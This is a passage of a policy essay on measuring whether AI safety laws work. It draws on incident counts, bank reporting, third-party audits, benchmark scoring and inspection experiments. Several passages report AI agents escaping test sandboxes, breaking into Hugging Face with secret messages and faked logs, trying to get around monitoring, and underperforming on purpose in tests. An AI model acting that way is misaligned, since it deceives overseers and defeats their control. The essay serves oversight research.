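The hacking list is stricter. It grades each attack by the strength of the evidence that AI was involved, and half of the 289 have the top grade, "confirmed". It recorded 27 attacks in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. Attackers are probably using AI more, but security firms are also looking harder for signs of it, and the site notes that it counts only what people noticed and wrote up. Nobody has named the model used in 170 of the attacks, so an evaluator can't tell whether any of the laws covers it.

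This list also gives a rough measure of how much the sources overlap. Only 57 of the attacks have two or more independent publishers, while 201 have just one. Such a small overlap suggests that many other attacks were never published. It could also mean that security firms seldom write up an attack that a rival has already described. In that case, the lists would overlap less than independent ones would, and the two-source formula would give too high a total.

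An evaluator who wants a separate count for each severity level can start with MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate every incident in the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but treats trends in the ratings as only indicative, because people submit incidents voluntarily and the sample is bound to be skewed.

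### What companies leave out

Companies know about incidents that never reach any of these lists. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured part of the gap in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies listed on US stock exchanges, and searched each company's filings with the securities regulator over the following 12 months. Companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents. For three more, they disclosed a directly related legal consequence without identifying the incident. In most other cases, the filings contained only general language about AI risks.

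The companies weren't necessarily breaking any law, because securities rules require disclosure only of what would matter to a reasonable investor. The seven disclosures mostly concerned financial losses or formal legal action, such as the property company Zillow's $304 million loss. In an exploratory check, the researchers found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents, though seven cases are too few to settle that. The study shows how many publicly known incidents can be missing from company disclosures when companies decide which events are important enough to report, as developers partly do under SB 53.

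The incidents in that study had at least reached the press. Axios reported in September (Mills 2026, *Scoop*) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escapes from test environments, hijacked websites and attempts to get around monitoring. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, and many of the attempts had failed. The figure isn't comparable with the database's few hundred incidents a year, but it suggests that a count based on press coverage would barely reflect a large change inside the companies.

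### Adjusting for exposure

Axios's sources also pointed out that Anthropic and other companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage of bad behaviour produces a huge number of incidents. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox, a sealed test environment, in 1.5 percent of test runs that the company had designed so that the model could finish its task only by escaping.

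Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests of this kind on one model, and it tries to escape in 1.5 percent of them, or 1,500 times. The next model tries in only 0.5 percent of tests, but the developer has become more careful and runs 600,000 of them, which gives 3,000 attempts. The count has doubled although the new model is a third as likely to try. If regulators judged companies by raw counts, a company could improve its record by testing less.

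Dividing incident counts by exposure works only if the unit of exposure makes sense. Agents now work on longer tasks, so a run can last one hour one year and ten hours the next. If incidents rise from 1 to 4 per 100 runs, the rate per run quadruples while the rate per hour falls by 60 percent. Hours are usually the better unit for agents, but the evaluator should choose the unit before seeing the results. The evaluator should also count tests designed to provoke misbehaviour separately from ordinary use.

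Only the developers know how many runs and hours there were. Without their figures, people calculate incident rates with whatever denominator they can find. The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but a boom in stories about AI companies' finances would lower that share even if harm did not fall.

### How banks came to report too much

Banks have been reporting suspicions to governments for much longer than AI developers have, and in some countries the number of reports has multiplied. *What Do Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture?* (Aziani and Nazzari, 2023) gives figures for Italy. The country's financial intelligence unit, which receives reports from banks and others, passed 18,823 of them to investigators in 2009 and 113,643 in 2020, about six times as many. Over the same period, the number of people whom police referred to prosecutors for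 money laundering only roughly doubled, from 1,161 to 2,300.

Over the whole period the financial police analysed 882,185 reports. About one in 19 helped an investigation already under way, and about one in 100 led to new criminal proceedings. Nearly 88 percent of those new proceedings concerned crimes other than laundering, such as fraud, loan-sharking and tax evasion, so an evaluator who counted only laundering cases would miss most of the proceedings the reports led to.

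The share of relevant reports fell as the volume grew. In 2012 the police analysed 17,245 reports and judged 71 percent relevant to investigators. In 2017 they analysed 147,436 and judged 19 percent relevant. The police analysed only 28 percent of the reports they received in 2012, and if they chose the most promising ones, as seems likely, the comparison exaggerates the decline. In 2017 they were also working through a backlog of old reports. The number of relevant reports still rose, from about 12,000 to 28,000, but the police had to read nearly nine times as many reports to find them.

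*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), an International Monetary Fund working paper by the economist Előd Takáts, explains why banks might report too much. In his model, a bank pays a fine if it fails to report a transaction that turns out to be money laundering, while reporting an innocent one costs it very little. As fines rise, banks report transactions they find less and less suspicious. Investigators can no longer tell which transactions worried the bank, so they can end up with less information even though they receive more reports.

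A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how this happens. Filing a report costs a bank $50. If the bank doesn't report a launderer's payment, there is a 10 percent chance that the authorities find out and fine it $50,000, so each failure to report costs $5,000 on average. Filing is cheaper whenever the bank thinks the chance of laundering is above 1 percent, because 1 percent of $5,000 is $50. If the fine rises to $500,000, filing is cheaper whenever the chance is above 0.1 percent.

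Suppose that under the lower fine the bank files 1,000 reports, 100 of them about real launderers, and under the higher fine it files 20,000, 150 of them about real launderers. Investigators have time to read 1,000 reports and can't tell which are the strongest. They find 100 launderers under the lower fine and seven or eight under the higher one.

Takáts suggested lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Fines can't fall too far, though, because a bank that faces no penalty has little reason to look for launderers. The Italian figures fit his model but don't show whether fines caused the growth. They also suggest a milder version of the problem, in which each report becomes less useful but total information still grows. His argument depends on investigators being unable to pick out the good reports, so better sorting software would weaken it.

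Even a clear statistical result can be hard to interpret when both measures are counts of reports. Aziani and Nazzari cite research on Italian provinces in which a 1 percent increase in banks' reports, relative to the size of the economy, was associated with a 0.31 percent fall in police reports of laundering. They take this as a sign of deterrence. But police reports include only the laundering that police notice, and the same research found that too many reports from banks can slow screening.

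### Writing a rule that produces useful counts

California currently has the opposite problem, too few reports, but that could change quickly if legislators widen SB 53's narrow threshold in response to the Hugging Face breach. Developers face penalties for failing to report but none for reporting too much, so a cautious legal department with tens of thousands of episodes in its company's logs might send the state all of them. Ziosi and colleagues include the sorting of incident information among the design choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

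A reporting rule should depend on facts that a developer can check. A bank has to judge whether a payment looks suspicious, which encourages it to report anything doubtful. It is much easier to establish whether an AI agent ran code on another organisation's servers, so developers would have less reason to report borderline cases to protect themselves.

Developers could report less serious events in a quarterly table instead of individually, giving the number of events at each level of severity and the total hours of agent use that quarter. An SB 53 incident report currently needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. It doesn't have to include hours of use or how the company learned of the incident. If the state knew which incidents companies had learned of from journalists, it could better judge how much of the overlap between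 lists came from press coverage.

Related events also need a common label. Aziani and Nazzari mention a study of 9,580 Dutch bank reports from the 1990s, in which 179 people appeared in 89 percent of the reports. Counting each report as a separate suspect would have greatly overstated the number of people involved. One AI agent that attacks 30 organisations could distort the figures in the same way if each victim and each developer files separately.

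Penalties should be much heavier for hiding a known incident than for misjudging a doubtful one. SB 53 already lets developers amend a report as they learn more, which makes it less risky to file early with incomplete information. Takáts's fee would be a mistake for AI for now, because there are only a handful of large developers and no evidence that they report too much. The state could watch for over-reporting by publishing the share of reports that led it to act, as is possible with the Italian data. If that share fell sharply as reports increased, the threshold would be too low or the staff too few.

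Regulators could also create a second list that doesn't depend on the press. Inspectors would draw a random sample of a developer's logs, look for incidents that meet the legal definition and check how many the developer had reported. If they found 30 and the developer had reported 12 of them, its reporting rate would be about 40 percent. Because the sample is random, publicity couldn't inflate the overlap between the two lists. But if one log in 10,000 contained an incident, inspectors would have to search about 300,000 logs to find 30. They would need software to do most of the searching, and it would miss some incidents. Illinois's auditors could do this work, but the law doesn't require them to.

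When a state changes its reporting rule, incident counts from before and after the change are no longer directly comparable. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical industries in which the number of recorded incidents depended heavily on reporting incentives and on whether staff could report confidentially or without punishment. A state that widens its definition of an incident should therefore ask developers to count under both the old and new definitions for at least a year. If the old definition gives 12 incidents and the new one gives 90, the change in wording accounts for 78 of them.

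## Testing whether required safeguards work

An evaluator who can't count a harm can still test the safeguards meant to prevent it, by doing what an offender would do and recording what happens. Because the evaluator knows how many attempts were made, the failure rate doesn't depend on anyone choosing to report. However, the test doesn't estimate how much harm a rule prevents.

### Asking for an untraceable company

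A shell company has no real business of its own. Most are legal, but a criminal can use one to hold money under a name that investigators can't trace. FATF standards therefore require that authorities be able to find out who really controls a company. In practice this depends on the agents who set companies up, because police powers stop at national borders and most company registries don't hold the information.

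In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies ask their customers for identification. They found 3,773 agents through web searches and invented 21 consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their business confidential. They sent 7,466 emails in the consultants' names to agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the agent needed. Only agents who demanded a certified copy of a government photo ID counted as fully compliant. Two people classified each reply independently, and a senior researcher settled any disagreement.

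Of the replies, 48 percent didn't ask for proper identification, and 22 percent didn't ask for any.

Many agents never replied, including 77 percent of those in the US sample. If they had stayed silent out of suspicion, the rules would be working better than the replies suggest. To test this, the researchers sent the silent agents a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90 percent ignored that too, which suggests that most of them don't answer strangers.

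Even if every silence and refusal counts as a success for the rules, about one email in 12 (8.4 percent) produced an offer of a company with no identity check. Criminals can keep asking, and if the agents' answers are independent, someone who emails 25 of them has an 89 percent chance of at least one such offer. AI filters have the same weakness. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts will probably fail at least once in 100 tries, unless the developer notices the failed attempts and closes the account. The average number of attempts a user needs to get past a safeguard is therefore more informative than the percentage blocked.

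Agents in rich countries complied least. A customer would have had to approach about 8 agents in developed countries to get an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and 25 in tax havens. Among agents who replied, 41.5 percent in the US sample asked for no documents at all, compared with 16.5 percent in the international sample. Since poorer countries manage to enforce the rules, Findley and colleagues infer that rich countries are unwilling to. Several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records, while the United States didn't license its agents. An evaluator who relied on reputation would have ranked the groups in almost the opposite order.

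The researchers also varied the emails at random, so any difference in the answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. The table gives the results for the international sample.

| What the email described or added | Offers with no identity check | Average number of agents to approach |
|---|---|---|
| A customer from a low-risk country | 8.7 percent | 11.5 |
| A customer from a highly corrupt country who worked in government procurement | 8.9 percent | 11.3 |
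| A customer with signs of a link to terrorist financing | 5.4 percent | 18.5 |
| A reminder of the FATF's rules | 9.0 percent | 11.2 |
| A reminder of the rules and possible penalties | 7.6 percent | 13.2 |
| An offer to pay extra for confidentiality | 6.0 percent | 16.6 |

Only the terrorism email made a statistically significant difference to these offers. Agents treated a likely corrupt official much like a Swedish consultant, although the FATF tells them to check riskier customers more closely. Reminding them of the rules had no significant effect, which suggests that they weren't failing to comply out of ignorance. In the US sample, however, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service cut the offers from 11.1 to 7.6 percent. American agents seem to have taken a familiar tax authority more seriously than agents elsewhere took the FATF.

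*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) checked how well laws on paper predict behaviour by comparing the test results with a score for the strictness of each country's laws in 2010. Agents in countries with stricter laws complied more, but the laws accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation. Among the major countries, the United States was the most striking exception, as agents there behaved far worse than its laws would suggest.

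The same paper reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after the FATF had tightened its standards on company ownership. Offers with no identity check rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, and full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Refusals also rose, from 10.5 to 14.5 percent. The two lists of agents differed, so this is weak evidence that compliance got worse, but it does not support the idea that ten years of stricter rules made untraceable companies harder to buy.

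The experiment gave credit only to agents who asked for documents, so it could have missed the effect of another reform, the public registers of company owners that several governments had created. Nobody verified the entries, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven", so the registers probably did little.

An AI regulator could copy most of this design. Testers would open ordinary accounts with each developer covered by the law, because a developer may be more careful when it knows that an official is asking. They would then send, in random order, requests that the developer has promised in its published framework to block and harmless requests on the same subjects. The harmless requests would reveal a filter that blocks the prohibited ones only by refusing everyone who asks about the subject.

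The regulator would need to decide beforehand how to use the results. Findley and colleagues never bought a company, and they destroyed all information identifying individual agents so that nobody could be punished. That was right for research, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer would have to keep the evidence.

### New York City's hiring law

Outsiders have already checked compliance with one AI rule, New York City's Local Law 144. The law has been in force since July 2023 and covers software that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. Every year, the employer must have an independent auditor test the software for race and gender bias. The employer must also publish the audit report and post a notice about the software with the job listing.

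For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 of them (4.6 percent) and notices for 13 (3.3 percent).

Most of the other employers may have broken no law. Some may not use such software, and the law gives employers wide discretion to decide whether theirs is covered. An outsider who finds no report can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Similarly, when a developer files no incident reports in California, an outsider can't tell whether it had no incidents to report or failed to report them.

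In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city agency that enforces Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. He called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing. His auditors rechecked 32 companies that the agency had already reviewed and found at least 17 problems, while the agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post. If the agency's one finding was among the 17, its reviews caught at most 6 percent of the problems.

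The auditors also tested the complaints system with 12 phone calls, and only three reached the right place. Even a working complaints line would have missed a lot, because applicants often don't know an employer has used AI on them (Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The agency had the most trouble finding the worst offenders, the employers that neither disclosed their software nor posted an audit.

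An evaluator who used only the agency's figures would have concluded that nearly all the reviewed companies obeyed the law, but the auditors overturned that conclusion by rechecking just 32 cases. Rechecking a sample is cheap and could be done every year.

Both checks concerned paperwork, however, and neither established whether the software treated applicants fairly. An evaluator could adapt Findley and colleagues' method to test that, sending employers pairs of applications identical except for a name suggesting the applicant's race or sex.

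### Who chooses and pays the checker

In New York City, employers hire the auditors who examine their software. Most audit systems work this way, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured problems this can cause.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution and report to the state's pollution board. As protections, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could lose it for inaccurate reports and could audit a plant for at most three years in a row.

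Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these protections hadn't worked. They sent independent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places soon afterward, and found that 29 percent of the audit readings falsely put pollution below the legal limit. The false readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors reported nearly three-quarters of plants in that range, while the engineers found only 19 percent there. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent.

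The low price of audits helps to explain this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, according to a summary of the study for policymakers by Duflo and colleagues. Some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the pollution board then tried a different system. Of 473 plants, they assigned 233 to it at random and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

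- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and false passes fell from 29 percent of readings to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

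Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much plants typically differ), or 28 percent according to the summary. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They risked the most from honest reports, because the pollution board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had temporarily cut off water or electricity to almost 10 percent of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less under a regulator that couldn't act on them, such as California's Office of Emergency Services.

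The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The researchers have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that the accuracy payments helped on their own. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### Outside checks at AI companies

The Illinois audit duty, due to begin in 2028, resembles the old system in Gujarat because the developer commissions its own auditor. The law bans financial interests, but the ban is aimed mainly at shareholders. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has the same motive to please the client as the Gujarat auditors who reported false readings.

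California's Senate Bill 813 (SB 813), which became law in September 2026, creates "independent verification organizations" to assess the risks of AI systems. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary and says that verifiers must remain independent of the companies they assess. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to act on the selection and regulation of verifiers, according to CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 813* (2026). Each verifier first reports to the agency and the legislature at least 12 months after its designation, so the earliest evidence may not arrive until 2029.

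The agency therefore has time to learn from Gujarat. It could define independence to include who picks and pays the verifier, and have a second verifier repeat a random share of the tests. This will be harder under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that dislikes its assigned verifier can decline to take part. The developers that volunteer may also be those most confident of passing, so good results would be weak evidence about other developers.

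Under an early draft of SB 813, if a certified AI system injured someone, courts would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A lenient verifier could therefore have sold legal protection. The enacted version, as CalMatters summarises it, contains no such presumption, so developers have less reason to look for a lenient verifier but also less reason to volunteer for certification.

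Anthropic proposed a compulsory version in its June 2026 framework. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see an unredacted copy of the developer's risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish a review stating any disagreement. The right to publish disagreement, which auditors in Gujarat's old system had little reason to use, is valuable, but the developer would still choose the evaluator.

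Some companies already give outside evaluators access to their work. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff from the evaluator METR had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto publication. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

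Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The access may be similar, but bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't choose or dismiss them, while METR is at Anthropic by agreement.

The terms of access can determine what an investigation finds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated the incident and fixed the problems.

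Those terms excluded much of what an evaluator of safeguards would want to know. The decision to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June fell within the 18 days, but the investigators could not judge whether it was reasonable. They could still establish a good deal about what the agents did, including the secret messages and faked logs, so their report is good evidence about the agents but almost none about how the company handled them. Anyone who cites an outside assessment as evidence that a safeguard works should first check the agreed scope.

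### What a safety score measures

Gujarat's engineers could catch false readings because they used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. AI safety has no agreed instrument, so two honest checkers can test the same model and get very different results.

Most tests of AI models use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a method for scoring the answers. In safety benchmarks, the scorer is usually another AI model that follows written instructions on what counts as unsafe. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, collected answers from 13 open-source models to the questions in five well-known benchmarks, then scored every answer with all five benchmarks' scorers. Because the scorers judged the same answers, any difference in the results came from the scoring alone. The table gives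 the results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Answers rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any degree of answer | 97 percent |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 45 percent |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35 percent |
| HEx-PHI | Help that breaks usage policies | 29 percent |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12 percent |

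If a developer's framework promised that no more than 20 percent of its model's answers to such questions would be unsafe, these models would meet the promise under one scorer and break it under the other four. A framework that sets a threshold without naming the scorer constrains the developer very little, because the developer can choose the scorer after seeing the answers.

Rankings are more reliable than scores, but only for the safest and least safe models, which kept roughly the same places under most combinations of questions and scorers. One model adapted for finance moved nine places. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The study used small open models, so the exact figures may not apply to the frontier models that the laws cover.

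Scorers can also mistake a refusal for a breach. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) made 225 attempts to get harmful material from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. An automated judge counted 40 percent of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers read all of those answers and found nothing usable. The judge had often scored well-organised refusals as successes. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 61 percent of attempts as successful and the researcher counted 46 percent.

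The judge found that GPT-4o failed one and a half times as often as Claude Sonnet 4, while the reader found that GPT-4o gave usable material in almost half the attempts and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. The reader was one person who kept no record of individual decisions, and both models are now old. But two automated graders using a stricter published standard also found a wide gap, rating 43 to 44 percent of GPT-4o's answers harmful, compared with 5 to 12 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's.

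Errors like these can hide the effect of a good safeguard. In a hypothetical example, a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests. The model gives 20 usable answers, and the judge also wrongly flags 100 refusals as breaches, so the reported total is 120. The developer then installs a filter that cuts the usable answers to 5, but the judge still flags 100 refusals. The reported total falls to 105, a drop of 12.5 percent, although the filter stopped 75 percent of the usable answers.

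A regulator can deal with both problems at modest cost. It can require developers to name the scorer in advance, keep the answers and let a second scorer rate them. Relevant experts can then read a random sample that includes answers the judge passed. Riegler and colleagues read only the flagged answers, so they could have missed harmful ones among the rest.

### When a test predicts harm

Safety laws aim to reduce harm to people, but even an accurate benchmark score measures only how a model responds to test questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent relied on pass or fail rates. Under such a rate, a model that gives one recipe for a nerve agent could get the same score as a model that tells one offensive joke. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of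 those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Pass rates also ignore how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

estimated frequency of unsafe answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using real chatbot conversations. The model refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm. Such requests made up 5 in every 10,000 real requests, so the model would give about 1 unsafe answer on self-harm per 100,000 requests. It refused 80.6 percent of test requests about violence and extremism, which made up 79 in every 10,000 real requests, so it would give about 150 unsafe answers on that topic per 100,000. The paper's own figure is equivalent to 1,150 per 100,000, which doesn't follow from its inputs. The model failed about 9 times as often on violence and extremism as on self-harm,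 but the estimated number of unsafe answers was about 140 times as high.

The correction makes the exposure visible, but it assumes that real users word their requests the way the test prompts are worded. Someone determined to get an answer will rephrase the request, so the true failure rate for the most dangerous users may be much higher. The correction also gives every unsafe answer the same weight, whether or not the user could use it.

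Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) test people as well as models in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. One group tries a task with ordinary tools such as a search engine, another group also has the AI model, and the model attempts the task alone. The "uplift" is the success rate of people with the model divided by the success rate of people without it. If 30 percent of people with the model succeed and 10 percent of people with only a search engine do, the uplift is 3. A model that only repeats information found in any library would have an uplift of about 1, even if a scorer found its answers alarming.

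To test a safeguard, the evaluator can add a group that uses the model with the safeguard switched on. Suppose 10 percent of people succeed without the model, 30 percent succeed with the model and no safeguard, and 12 percent succeed with the safeguard on. The safeguard has then removed 18 of the 20 percentage points that the model added, or 90 percent. This result is much closer than a refusal rate to the effectiveness figure needed in the chain from rule to harm.

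Nobody can ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so these trials use safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first checking that results on a stand-in predict results on similar tasks, for example by requiring that the stand-in explain more than a quarter of the variation. That could leave up to three-quarters unexplained, which is a weak basis for declaring a model safe. They also suggest planning trials to detect the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold uplift. A trial only large enough to detect a fivefold uplift could easily miss a model that doubles the number of people able to carry out an attack.

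Human trials can take months, and a developer may have released a new model by then. Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, but this approach has the scoring problems described above. The estimates could still help a regulator decide which models need a full trial.

Few public tests exist for some dangers. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice. More than 90 percent of the relevant questions concerned made-up facts or unreliable performance, and none tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. The gap is unsurprising because most of the six benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, and developers have since run their own tests, such as Anthropic's sandbox trials. Still, a model may have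 many good benchmark results that don't cover the risks a frontier AI law was written to control.

A test should also cover the whole system people use, including the model's tools. Riegler and colleagues found that a small model with purpose-built tools recovered all nine planted software flaws, but without those tools it recovered none that a crash test could confirm. For a developer's internal agents, the system includes the staff who receive the alerts. An evaluator could trigger a realistic alert without warning and time how long the staff take to stop the agents. Models may also behave differently when tested, for example by deliberately performing worse than they can.

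## Separating the effect of the rules from everything else

Tests can show that a safeguard works, but not that a law is responsible for it. To show that, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without the law, usually by comparison with firms, places or periods that the law didn't affect. Researchers have made such comparisons in studies of workplace inspections, data breaches and surgery.

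### Inspections chosen by lottery

Ordinary records don't reliably show whether safety inspections prevent injuries. Inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, and the inspections look useless. Injury rates also tend to drop after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspections look better than they are.

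California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, gave researchers a way around both problems by randomly selecting some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency hadn't picked. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction in injuries could be as small as 2 percent. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales.

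Levine (2012) told a House of Representatives subcommittee why the team had not used the injury logs that companies must keep. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make the company improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even if the workplace is safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after the federal regulator fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The team used workers' compensation claims instead, because an inspection doesn't change a company's reasons for recording those. AI developers' incident reports have the same weakness as the injury logs.

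The design was weaker than a true lottery because the researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the names. Instead, they built their comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor's review therefore rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

A later study by the same three researchers had the full list. It followed 13,251 of the most hazardous workplaces, from which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had chosen by lottery which to inspect. According to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, workplaces chosen for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over that year and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 percent of the chosen workplaces, so the effect of an actual visit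 was a reduction of about 4 percent. The result narrowly missed statistical significance.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version, reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 percent. It covers a longer period, and part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers treated the comparison group. Within the next three years, inspectors visited 24 percent of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which made the two groups more alike and hid some of the effect. The 4 percent figure comes from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, so it deserves at least as much weight as the 9 percent.

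Both studies measure the effect of inspecting firms that are already subject to the rules. They can't show what the rules achieve at firms that comply without an inspection, or how many firms behave better because they might be inspected. Random inspections of AI developers would likewise measure the effect of inspecting them, which could be large even if the law itself did little, or small because the law was already working.

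Levine also warned about judging voluntary schemes by their members. OSHA runs a programme for workplaces with good safety practices, and members have injury rates far below their industry's average. But a workplace can't join or stay in the programme unless its rate is below average. Suppose 100 firms adopt the programme's methods, the methods do nothing, and 40 firms happen to have fewer injuries over the next two years. Only those 40 can join, so the programme looks like a success. Evaluators could make the same mistake with California's voluntary scheme for verifying AI systems.

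### Laws that start at different times

When states adopt similar laws in different years, those that haven't acted yet can serve as the comparison for those that have. US states adopted laws in this staggered way to make companies tell people when their personal data has been stolen or exposed. California had the only such law until 2005. Eight states followed that year and 19 in 2006, and by the end of 2009, 45 states had one.

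Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used this timing to estimate that the laws cut identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. They measured identity theft by complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona's high rate of identity theft, and for changes that hit all states at once, such as a new kind of fraud. They attributed to the law only the remaining change in a state around the time its own law began.

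These adjustments reversed the result. Identity theft complaints nationally rose from about 154,000 in 2002 to 266,000 in 2009, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that the laws made identity theft worse.

The researchers also checked whether the states hit hardest had passed laws sooner, which would have biased the comparison, and found no such pattern. Because publicity about a new law could prompt more victims to complain, they controlled for the number of mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers from each state, and the result held.

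The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An analysis of data up to 2007 put the reduction at only 2 percent, as Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. An earlier full version of the paper, with data to 2009, gives 5.7 percent, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 9.8 percent. That version counts all identity theft complaints, although many thefts begin with a stolen wallet or a phishing email. If data breaches cause about 35 percent of identity thefts, a 6.1 percent fall in the total would mean that thefts caused by breaches fell by about 17 percent. That would be a large effect for a notification letter, especially as one survey found that 44 percent of identity theft victims had ignored theirs.

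An average across these laws also hides differences between them. Aniket Kesari's more recent study, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, found that requiring companies to tell only consumers had little effect. Requiring them to tell state regulators as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10 percent. Laws that didn't exempt low-risk breaches increased reports by 4 percent. Kesari calls these laws counterproductive, but the increase could also mean that people who received more warnings noticed or reported more thefts.

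The 10 percent figure is mildly encouraging for AI laws, which rely heavily on reports to the state. But it comes from laws that cover thousands of companies and a crime with hundreds of thousands of recorded victims a year.

### Why the surgical checklists seemed to stop working

Without a comparison group, an evaluator can only compare the years before and after a rule and has to assume that nothing else changed. In one well-known case in medicine, studies of this kind disagreed widely.

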